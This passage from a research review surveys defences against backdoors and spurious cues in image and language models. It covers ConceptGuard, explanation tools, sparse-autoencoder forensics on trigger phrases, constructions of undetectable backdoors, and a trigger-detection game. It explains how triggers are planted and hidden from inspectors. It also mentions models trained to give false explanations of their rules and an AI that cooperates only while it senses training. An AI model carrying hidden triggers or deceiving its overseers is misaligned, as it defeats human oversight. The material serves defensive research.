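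### Splitting the concepts into groups

*Guarding the Gate*, by several of the same researchers, describes a defence called ConceptGuard. It groups concepts with similar names, trains a separate head on each group, and combines the heads' predictions by vote. A trigger whose concepts all lie in one group can corrupt only one vote, and if they are spread over several groups, each head receives only part of the trigger.

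The table gives attack success rates in per cent, with 5% of the training images poisoned.

| Data | Groups | Attack | Without ConceptGuard | With ConceptGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 4 | CAT | 44.66 | 11.55 |
| Birds | 4 | CAT+ | 89.68 | 17.16 |
| Animals | 6 | CAT | 48.24 | 13.68 |
| Animals | 6 | CAT+ | 63.81 | 9.24 |

On the birds, clean accuracy stayed at about 78 to 79% under attack, with or without the defence. How well the defence worked depended heavily on the number of groups. With four groups on the animal data, ConceptGuard cut the success rate of CAT+ to 5.36% but left CAT at 48.77%, slightly above the undefended rate. With five groups, CAT succeeded 10.54% of the time and CAT+ 67.54%. Someone who doesn't know which attack to expect has no way to choose between four and five groups. With 10% of the bird images poisoned, CAT+ still succeeded 28% to 57% of the time, depending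 on the number of groups.

ConceptGuard also comes with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose the winning species gets N₁ votes and the runner-up N₂. Each trigger concept can corrupt at most one head, and a corrupted head can take one vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up. The prediction therefore cannot change as long as the number of trigger concepts is at most

(N₁ − N₂)/2,

or slightly less where the rule for breaking ties favours the runner-up. Even if all the heads agree, this covers two trigger concepts with four groups and three with six. The triggers in the experiments had 20 and 17 concepts, so the guarantee did not apply to any result in the table.

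Adding more groups would not help much. To cover 20 trigger concepts, 40 heads would have to agree, which leaves each head with about three of the 116 bird concepts. Three yes-or-no concepts have only eight combinations, too few to tell 200 species apart.

The proof also seems to have a gap. It treats a head as corrupted only if its group contains a trigger concept, but the attacker changes the species labels of the poisoned photographs as well, and every head trains on those wrong labels.

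ConceptGuard can weaken a backdoor without finding it. It does not show whether the data were poisoned or which species was the target. It also requires retraining on the labelled data, so a hospital or company that receives only the finished model cannot use it.

*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) describes a check for a different defect, found in models that select part of the input and predict from that part. Such a model can create a spurious cue during training even if the data contain none, much as the selectors in Jethani and colleagues' work passed on the answer through the position of a pixel, so cleaning the data does not prevent the defect. The paper's method attacks the trained model to expose the cue, then uses the result to guide further training. It worked in experiments on text and graphs.

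### When nobody suspects the cue

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran the classic test of whether analysis reveals an unsuspected cue in a dense model. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, they start from an engineer who receives a network that detects knee arthritis by a hospital tag on the X-ray, and ask whether post hoc tools would alert her to the tag when she knows nothing about it.

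The researchers planted three cues in the training images for one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. The images were hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. To check whether a model had learned a cue, they added it to images the model had assigned to other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the cue's class. A model counted as defective if this rate was above 85%, and as normal if it was below 10% for all three cues.

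Adebayo and colleagues tested heatmaps and two other kinds of tool. Concept activation measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user supplies, and training point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. The engineer is likely to look at ordinary images without the cue, so the researchers compared the explanations for defective and normal models on such images and found no reliable difference. On images with the cue, heatmaps and concept activation revealed the tag and the stripes but were less effective for the blur. Heatmaps also gave false positives, suggesting that a normal model depended on a cue when it did not.

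They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. Some participants were told about possible cues. Only concept activation helped them recognise a defective model, and only when the cue was visible. None of the tools helped the participants who were not told.

The weakness found in the reading studies also appears with dense models, where people confirmed a cue they had in mind but missed one they hadn't thought of. The blur is also similar to JPEG compression in ProtoPNet, because in both cases a person can look at the right region and see nothing wrong.

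Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations may contain the evidence even if people cannot see it. For each of three cues (a small square, a stripe and random noise), they trained 100 models with the cue planted and 100 without. They then trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart using the explanations from 140 of these models, and tested it on the other 60. On pictures of simple shapes, the classifier was right 72 to 83% of the time from heatmaps, 80 to 89% from influential training images, and 71 to 74% from extracted concepts, compared with 50% for guessing.

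So a machine can detect traces that people overlook. But half of the 140 models had learned the same cue that the classifier later had to detect, so only the human user was encountering it for the first time. An auditor who could train 70 models with the right cue would already know what it was.

### Letting software propose the suspects

More recent work tries to find cues that researchers don't already suspect by having language models propose them. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) did this for text classifiers in *UNMASK*. They trained two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. A larger language model then read 5,000 training examples without their labels and proposed patterns that might serve as shortcuts. It wrote each pattern as a small program that returns true or false for any text, such as one that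 checks whether the second sentence contains a negation.

Ravuru and Srivastava kept only the patterns that statistical tests linked to a label in one part of the data and again in another, which left ten for this task. A model may not use a pattern that appears in the data, so they tested each one. A language model edited the sentences to remove the pattern while keeping their relationship the same, and a second language model checked the edit. If the classifier's probability for "contradiction" falls from 0.90 to 0.70 after the edit (made-up numbers), the pattern accounts for up to 20 percentage points. They counted a pattern as a shortcut if the average fall was more than 3 points and statistically significant.

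BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. One pattern multiplied the odds of its label by ten in the data, so it would have ranked near the top of a list of correlations. Only the intervention showed that neither model relied on it.

They also ran the test on film reviews, where words such as "brilliant" correlate with the label because they express the sentiment. The test flagged none of the 13 candidates as shortcuts, which Ravuru and Srivastava take as a sign that it works as a filter. This control is weaker than it sounds because an edit that must keep a review positive will replace one positive word with another, so the prediction would barely change even in a model that relied entirely on positive words.

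Ravuru and Srivastava used the shortcuts to repair BERT on a collection of online comments. They built balanced groups of examples based on the shortcuts and retrained only the last layer. Accuracy on the group where the model did worst rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as the 70.1% that other researchers had reached with hand-made group labels.

UNMASK comes closer than Adebayo and colleagues' tools to finding a cue that no user suspected, but researchers had already described the main shortcuts in the sentence data, and the language model that proposed them may have been trained on those papers. Because nobody planted the cues, the number of shortcuts that the search missed is unknown, and "nine of ten" is only the share of proposed patterns that BERT used. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that a pattern has to be expressible as a short program, which excludes topic and style. The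 edits may also change more than the pattern, and they often removed several patterns at once, so the measured falls are upper limits for each one. A rare trigger would be hard to find this way because it might appear in few or none of the 5,000 examples.

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, apply a similar idea to sound. They cut out the moments of a recording that explain a classifier's decisions, have several audio-language models describe them, and use a language model to find what the descriptions have in common. In data where they controlled which sounds occurred together, the method reliably found shortcuts that classifiers had learned, such as recognising applause by the laughter around it. Like UNMASK, it can only find cues that a model can put into words.

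An older automated method groups the heatmaps of many images by similarity, so that images classified for the same reason should end up together. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, applied it to image classifiers with complex cues and very few images that break the pattern, and it struggled. Ordinary accuracy tests also miss cues under these conditions.

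### Rules planted in language models

To find out how often analysis succeeds, researchers need models whose hidden behaviour they know exactly. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 copies of Gemma 2, a small Google language model with about two billion weights. Each copy learned a hidden rule, a decision tree that used one to four of ten named facts to answer yes or no. The rule applied to one of three settings: buying a car, choosing a film, or violating a safety policy. In the safety setting, for example, a model might break the policy when oversight is low and logging is off.

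A third of the models learned to explain their answers by their true rule, a third learned to give a false rule that used entirely different facts, and the rest learned no explanation. These models are not interpretable by design, because they don't compute their answers from their explanations. But the false explanations are a clear example of what happens when an analyst trusts a misleading explanation.

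For each model, a language model (GPT-5.1) received ten random inputs with the model's answers, plus the output of at most one tool, and had to work out the rule. A second language model then applied that rule to 90 further inputs. The table gives the percentage of answers it predicted correctly, with a margin of about 2 points either way.

| Information besides the ten examples | No explanation learned | True explanation learned | False explanation learned |
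|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| None, with a search over decision trees instead of a language model | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

Gradients measure how much a small change in the words for each fact would change the answer, and relevance patching refines this idea. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature means one thing. Circuit tracing uses similar features to draw the path from input to answer.

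A model's truthful explanation of itself helped more than any tool, while a false one was slightly worse than no explanation. When the models did not explain themselves truthfully, the two gradient methods improved on the ten examples alone by 2.6 to 4.7 points. The sparse autoencoder and circuit tracing gave no reliable improvement.

The last row shows the result of a search that lists decision trees fitting the ten examples and lets them vote, without looking inside the model. With false explanations, it reached 78.5%, practically the same as relevance patching, the best tool. The search had an unfair advantage because it knew that the rule was a decision tree, which an auditor of a real model would not know. Still, the comparison shows how little of the hidden rule the tools extracted. For rules with four facts, relevance patching reached 60.8% and the examples alone 57.2%, while always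 giving the more common answer can score up to 60%.

The tools did better at identifying which facts a rule used than at recovering the rule itself. When the models had learned no explanation, relevance patching identified the facts with an F1 score of 78.4%, compared with 61.6% for the examples alone. Zhong and colleagues also found that whether a fact belonged to the rule accounted for more than half of the variation in the relevance patching scores, but about 2% or less of the variation in the sparse autoencoder feature scores. Those features mostly reflected the content of the input, such as which facts it mentioned, and hardly showed which facts the model used to decide.

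Zhong and colleagues then gave an AI agent about 25 hours to improve the analysis. It tried 78 variants and gained one or two points over relevance patching.

They argue that methods that struggle in such a simple setting are unlikely to solve harder ones. That seems right for the tools as tested, but the analyst could not choose her questions, a restriction that a real auditor would not accept. Changing one fact at a time and watching the answer is an easy way to find out which facts matter, and it needs no access to the model's internals. The planted rules also apply to every input, which makes them more like spurious cues than backdoors. If a rule applied only when a rare word was present, ten random examples would almost certainly not contain that word.

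### A feature that detects the trigger but does not control it

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, studied actual backdoors in Gaperon, a family of English and French language models whose developers had planted harmless triggers. A certain three-word phrase after an English prompt makes the model continue in French, and another phrase makes it continue in German. The triggers work up to 99% of the time.

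Antoun and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the internal activity of models with one and eight billion weights. They looked for features that were active on prompts containing a trigger but not on ordinary translation requests or samples of the training text. Including the translation requests rules out features that merely represent French or German. They then tested each candidate by switching it off on triggered prompts, which should stop the change of language, and by switching it on in ordinary English prompts, which should cause it.

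In a middle layer of the larger model, some features identified the trigger perfectly or almost perfectly. They appeared in the outputs of the layer's two main components and in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds. Only those in the residual stream gave real control. In the best French case, switching them off reduced the share of French continuations from 82% to 3%, and switching one on made 89% of ordinary prompts continue in French. In one of the two components, a feature that detected the French trigger perfectly had practically no effect when switched on or off.

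Switching off features in the residual stream reduced German continuations from 92% to zero, but switching them on in the same layer did not produce German. Antoun and colleagues suggest that this is because German made up less than 1% of the training text, so the model had less German ability for a single feature to activate.

An auditor has to test a suspicious feature before removing it, because the feature may only detect the trigger. In PIP-Net, by contrast, setting a prototype's weight to zero always removes its contribution. This is an advantage of a readable design, although the auditor may still fail to find the right prototype.

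The success of the search depended on knowing the trigger. Antoun and colleagues got their strongest results when they trained the autoencoders on text in which about 1% of the examples contained a trigger. In a late layer, the best French detector scored an F1 of 0.96 with that text and 0.30 with the normal mixture, in which 0.02% of the examples contained a trigger.

They also approximated an audit in which the analyst does not know the trigger, by training autoencoders on text without it. Features in the middle layer still detected the French trigger with an F1 of 0.82 and the German one with 0.91. But the researchers picked out those features using prompts that contained the trigger, which a real auditor could not do. Anyone who already knew the trigger would not need the autoencoders, because they could type it in and see the language change.

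Another problem with the blind version is that switching off a feature first requires replacing the model's internal numbers with the autoencoder's approximation of them. With the autoencoders that gave the most control over language, this step alone reduced French continuations to 16% and German ones to zero, so the researchers could not test whether removing a feature would have disabled the backdoor. In the late layer, where the approximation preserved the behaviour, switching features off reduced French from 75% to 39% and German from 92% to 39%. Attempts to train autoencoders for a model with 24 billion weights failed, which is a concern because that model is small by current standards.

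### What a fair comparison would need

These results cannot be compared directly with those of the reading studies because none of them gives the share of hidden defects that people found. The 9 of 10 patterns that BERT used are a share of suspected patterns, the 79.7% in the table for Gemma measures predicted answers, and the result reported for the skin-lesion repair in PIP-Net is a change in accuracy. The people involved also differed in how much they knew beforehand, from participants who had never heard of a cue to researchers who had the trigger phrase.

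A fair comparison would plant the same defect in a transparent and a dense model that are equally accurate. PIP-Net has been trained on skin lesions with a ResNet-50 encoder, so a natural comparison would be an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the same photographs, with the same trigger in the corner. Even at equal accuracy, one model might have learned the defect more strongly and so be easier to catch. Adding the cue and counting how many predictions switch, as Adebayo and colleagues did, would show whether both models depend on it to the same degree.

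The people searching for the defect should have the same time, skills and access to training data for both models, and nobody should tell them what kind of defect to expect. Some of the models should have no defect, because otherwise a person who calls every model defective gets a perfect score, much as the readers who flagged nearly every concept list did well on F1. A third group should apply post hoc tools to the transparent model. Without that group, better results from analyzing the dense model would not show whether the readable design helps or hinders an analyst.

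Both sides also need the same definition of finding a defect. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that claims about a model's workings should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. One way to apply this is to count a defect as found only if someone names a change to the input and correctly says in advance how the model's prediction will respond. Someone reading prototypes and someone analysing gradients could both meet this standard.

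The test would have to be large, because if readers found 12 of 20 defects and analysts 15 of 20, the difference could easily be chance. Researchers would need about 150 defective models of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 60% and 75%. Reading that many models is a lot of work for people, but Zhong and colleagues trained 720 models and automated the analysis.

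None of the experiments described here meets these conditions. Lai and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse only on a concept model, while Antoun and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues worked only with dense models. Delzer and Bender planted cues under controlled conditions, but they did so to compare methods of correcting image classifiers. For language models, Gao and colleagues have done some of the groundwork by comparing weight-sparse transformers with dense ones of similar ability. Researchers could start by planting the same trigger phrase in both models of such a pair and giving each model to analysts who do not know the phrase.

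## Can any kind of model guarantee that a backdoor will be found?

Giving analysts models with planted trigger phrases would show how often they find the backdoors that somebody thought to plant, but only a proof could show that they can find one built to defeat their tests. Researchers have proved that, for some models, every efficient inspection will miss a well-made backdoor. They have also proved that, for one very simple kind of model and under strict conditions, a check that takes little computation catches nearly every trigger.

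### Hiding a backdoor in the random numbers

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on applications it has held back. But the company keeps a secret key that lets it flip the decision on any application by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the loan amount. The company could sell this service to applicants.

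If the bank can only submit applications and read the answers, the company can backdoor any model. It adds a component that checks the input for a digital signature, a code that is easy to verify but infeasible to forge. If the signature is valid, the component determines the model's answer. No efficient procedure can find an input on which the original and backdoored models give different answers. Someone who examined the model's internals might still notice the signature checker.

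The more surprising construction hides a backdoor even from an inspector who has every weight and all the training data. It uses a random-features model with an untrained encoder. The encoder computes each feature by multiplying the inputs by a list of random numbers, adding up the products and taking the cosine of the total. Training adjusts only the head, an ordinary weighted sum of these features.

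A cosine changes sign when its angle moves by half a turn. The company draws the random numbers so that adding the key to any input moves every feature's angle by half a turn, give or take whole turns. All the features then change sign together, and so does the total. With three features and made-up numbers:

| Feature | Weight | Value, ordinary input | Product | Value, input with key | Product |
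|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.6 | −0.8 | −1.6 |
| 2 | 1.0 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Total | | | 1.9 | | −1.9 |

The arithmetic is correct in both cases, and the company trained the head honestly on honest data. It tampered only with the random numbers.

To find the backdoor, an inspector would have to notice that these numbers line up with a secret direction. Distinguishing them from ordinary random numbers is a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. Earlier work showed that it is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which nobody knows how to solve efficiently. The rest of the training runs the same program on both kinds of numbers, so any efficient test that could distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one could also distinguish the numbers, and thereby solve the lattice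 problems. This applies to every efficient interpretability tool, including those not yet invented.

The assumption seems to have held up so far. Most of the post-quantum encryption standards from NIST, the US standards agency, rest on related lattice problems. In a joint statement with Anthropic on December 5, 2026, OpenAI reported that the weaknesses their researchers had found in other internet cryptography do not affect those standards. The statement does not mention Continuous Learning With Errors.

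The company ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, so proof of that would not protect the bank. The bank would also have to supply the random numbers or generate them jointly with the company. This is practical if the bank knows which algorithm it wants and is only buying computing power, but much harder if the company also designs the training.

### How far the theorem reaches

According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), the 2022 construction covers only networks with a single layer of features, whose weights come from a known random distribution. The weights of a pretrained network follow no known distribution, so there is no clean distribution to compare them with. The proof therefore doesn't apply to the ResNet-18 encoder in the knee model, or to most of the encoders in earlier sections.

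*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the idea to deep networks whose first layer is random and stays fixed during training. The later layers can be almost anything, as long as they don't stretch or shrink distances too much. If the first layer compresses n input values to m, even a test with unlimited computing power can tell a backdoored model from a clean one only by a margin of roughly √(m/n), ignoring a logarithmic factor. With n = 1,000,000 and m = 100, the margin is about 1%.

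With this backdoor, though, the key changes every input value but leaves the output almost the same, which nobody without the key can do efficiently. The backdoor could hide a change that the model ought to react to, but it does not let the key's owner choose the output.

Bogdanov and colleagues also point out a weakness in the cosine version. Someone without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work at least as well as the key does. The backdoor is undetectable, but it gives its owner little advantage over a determined outsider.

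Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the cosine version with two standard Python libraries. Their model had 64 inputs and 1,200 random features, and the key changed ten of the inputs. The backdoored model was 68.8% accurate and a clean one 68.4%. Adding the key flipped 86.9% of predictions, and between 99.8% and 99.9% after they corrected a parameter. Six comparisons of the models' weights and behaviour showed no significant difference.

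These comparisons are weak evidence that the backdoor is undetectable. They tested, for instance, whether the weights looked normally distributed or varied unusually much in any direction. None tested for the pattern that the key leaves, in which the random numbers cluster in evenly spaced bands along the secret direction. The key also has only ten entries, whereas lattice cryptography works with hundreds of dimensions, and Collins and colleagues say they chose their sizes for convenience. The experiment does show that the trigger works and that planting it takes no special tools.

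In one of their controls, a random key, presumably of the same size, flipped 48.9% of predictions, which supports the point about outsiders. A shift that large scrambles this model's predictions, so an outsider who tried a few random shifts would soon get the other answer too, though less reliably than with the real key.

### What a concept layer would add

Nobody has combined this construction with named concepts, but its effect is easy to work out. If a concept model computed every concept as a weighted sum of the random features, with no constant added, the key would reverse all the concept scores at once. A "white wing" score of 0.9 would become 0.1, and a "dark belly" score of 0.2 would become 0.8. The weights would still pass every efficient test, because the concept layer only adds further honest training on top of the same random numbers.

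However, a reader with the photograph would see that every item on the list was wrong. A subtler construction might reverse only a few concepts. Still, readable parts could help people catch a backdoor when somebody uses it, even if no inspection could have found it beforehand.

People can also try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and averaging the answers. If the noise is much larger than the change the trigger makes, inputs with and without the trigger get nearly the same answer. But the user has to guess how large the trigger is. More noise makes the model less accurate, and an attacker who knows the noise level can use a bigger trigger.

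A little further training is not a reliable remedy either. They show that anyone can replace a network with three copies that take a majority vote, so that a slight change to any single weight doesn't affect the answer. Gradient descent, the usual training method, then leaves the network exactly as it was. It is an open question whether the cosine backdoor could survive further training.

### Catching the trigger when it arrives

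Because inspecting a model in advance can be hopeless, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, gave the defender an easier task. The defender has to judge one particular input at the moment it arrives. They define the task as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an original model and a distribution of ordinary inputs.
2. Chance picks one of these inputs as the trigger.
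3. The attacker builds a backdoored model of the same kind. It must give a different answer on the trigger, but may differ from the original on at most a fraction ε of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original model with an ordinary input or the backdoored model with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to tell which it is. The defender can see the whole model.

A defender can win half the time by guessing. How much better a defender can do depends on the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a kind of model is. It is the largest number of inputs that models of this kind can label in every possible combination. Models that answer "yes" when one measurement is above some cut-off have a VC dimension of 1. They can give a single patient either answer, but with two patients, no cut-off gives "yes" to the one with the lower measurement and "no" to the other. A linear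 head on k yes-or-no concepts has a VC dimension of k + 1.

With VC dimension d and unlimited computing time, the best defender wins with a probability between 1 − 15dε and 1 − ½(d − 1)ε. Where either formula gives less than ½, that bound is ½ instead. The table gives these bounds for two linear heads, on 10 and 112 concepts, and for a deep encoder with eleven million weights. The number of weights is a rough stand-in for the encoder's VC dimension, which could be higher.

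| VC dimension | ε | The best defender wins at least | No defender can guarantee more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 in 1,000 | 83.5% | 99.5% |
| 113 | 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 94.4% |
| 113 | 1 in a million | 99.8% | 99.99% |
| 11 million | 1 in a million | 50% | 50% |
| 11 million | 1 in 10 billion | 98.4% | 99.9% |

An attacker can change a flexible model's answer on one input without affecting its answers on others, so the change leaves fewer traces. Backdoors are much easier to detect in simple heads than in deep networks. But the rows for linear heads apply only if the attacker can change only the head. An attacker who can also change the encoder can use the flexibility of the whole model.

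The winning strategy uses only the model's outputs. The defender draws ordinary inputs, records the model's output on each, trains a fresh model on these examples, and runs it on the suspicious input. The sample is small enough that it will probably miss the few inputs on which the backdoored model misbehaves, so the fresh model will probably give the output the original model would have given without the backdoor. The defender repeats this many times and flags the input if most of the fresh models disagree with the model under test. In general this takes exponential time, but it is efficient if an efficient algorithm can learn that kind of model from examples.

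### Where efficient defence fails

Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists for Boolean circuits of polynomial size. These are networks of simple logic gates whose size grows moderately with the length of the input. Almost any practical program can be written as such a circuit, including a neural network with rounded weights.

The proof assumes that two cryptographic tools exist. The first is a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The attacker uses it to build a model whose answers look like coin tosses to anyone without the secret key. The second is indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart two that behave identically. The attacker changes the model's answer on the trigger alone, then scrambles the changed model. To notice the change, a defender would need to know the right answer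 for that input, which looks like a coin toss without the key. So no efficient defender can do meaningfully better than guessing whether the model has a backdoor.

A defender with unlimited computing time would win this game almost every time, because the two models differ on only one input. The defender could also win easily with the original key, so Christiano and colleagues suggest studying defenders who know how the model was made. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a construction, but find it much more plausible that a trained network is obfuscated in a looser sense.

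### A check that works for decision trees

A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about the input, one at a time, until it reaches a leaf that holds the answer. Its explanation is the path it took. Christiano and colleagues found a very fast defence for trees of moderate size when every input bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The defender counts the questions on the path and flags the input if there are too many.

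In a tree with 1,024 leaves and inputs of 64 random bits, each new question halves the share of inputs still on the path. A leaf reached after 20 or more questions therefore receives at most 2⁻²⁰ of the inputs, about one in a million. The tree has at most 1,024 such leaves, so together they receive at most 1,024 × 2⁻²⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰ of the inputs, or about 0.1%. The trigger is random, so its path in the original tree almost certainly had no more than 19 questions.

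Now suppose the backdoored tree differs from the original on at most 2⁻⁵⁰ of inputs. Inputs that share the trigger's path in both trees get the same output as the trigger from each tree. The two trees therefore disagree on all of these inputs, so they make up at most 2⁻⁵⁰ of all inputs. The trigger's path in the original tree has at most 19 questions. If its path in the backdoored tree had 30 or fewer, at most 49 answers would define this group of inputs, and the group would contain at least 2⁻⁴⁹ of all inputs, which is too many. The trigger's path in the backdoored tree must therefore have at least 31 questions.

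A defender who raises the alarm at 20 questions gives a false alarm on at most 0.1% of ordinary inputs and misses at most 0.1% of triggers. The check takes about as long as a single prediction. The general proof requires ε to be below δ²/s², where s is the number of leaves and δ is the permitted error rate. With the numbers above, this bound is 2⁻⁴⁰.

The condition is strict. For a backdoor that affects one input in a million, the same argument shows only that the two paths together have about 20 questions, which is normal for a tree of this size.

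This defence is an analysis of the trained model, and it takes little computation because the tree's structure is simple. Someone reading a path of 31 sensible questions might see nothing wrong, because its length looks suspicious only once they calculate how rarely ordinary inputs go that deep.

The same idea already fails for Boolean formulas, which combine inputs of 0 or 1 using "and" and "or". In an example by Thomas Read, the original formula outputs 1 when the last two inputs are both 1. The backdoored formula gives a different answer for only one combination of inputs, in which every input is 1 except the last. Written plainly, the backdoored formula contains a part that almost never outputs 1, which a defender could look for. But Read rearranged it so that every "and" and "or" gate receives each possible pair of values on at least an eighth of random input combinations. No part then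 looks unusual, so the defender would have to rewrite the formula before checking it, even though all of it is open to inspection.

Something similar might happen to a reader who checks a weight-sparse model node by node. It is unknown whether an efficient defence exists for all formulas of moderate size.

### Outside the conditions of the proof

Real attackers choose their triggers. Suppose a correct tree for drug doses contains an exception for patients with a rare combination of conditions, which it reaches after 45 questions. An attacker could delete that exception, so these patients would reach a leaf after perhaps five questions, along with many others, and get the wrong dose. Counting questions would not reveal the missing rule. The game avoids this problem because a random trigger would almost never be such a patient.

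Christiano and colleagues see the random choice of trigger as the main difference between their game and the danger that interests them. That danger is an AI system that cooperates only while it detects signs of being in training, and those signs would not be chosen at random.

The proof for trees also needs the input bits to be independent, or nearly so, and concepts are not. In the made-up bird data from the discussion of concept names, 980 of 1,000 birds had a belly and wing of matching colour. If the original tree tested only whether the wing is white, and the backdoored tree tested only whether the belly is white, they would disagree on 20 of the 1,000 birds. Every path in both trees would have only one test. If the bits were independent, the trees would disagree on half of all inputs.

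Correlated concepts could also make the check fail if somebody trained a backdoored tree by poisoning the concept labels. Lai and colleagues' trigger combined 20 concept values, but if two of those values never occur together in real birds, a tree can single out the trigger with two questions instead of 20.

Even a perfect check of the tree would cover only how the tree handles its inputs. In the proof, those inputs are raw bits, which nobody can tamper with inside the model. In a concept model with a tree as its head, they are the outputs of a deep encoder, which is much closer to the general circuits that have no efficient defence. If a sticker in the corner of a photograph makes the encoder output "irregular border" for a smooth mole, the tree will follow a short, ordinary path to "malignant".
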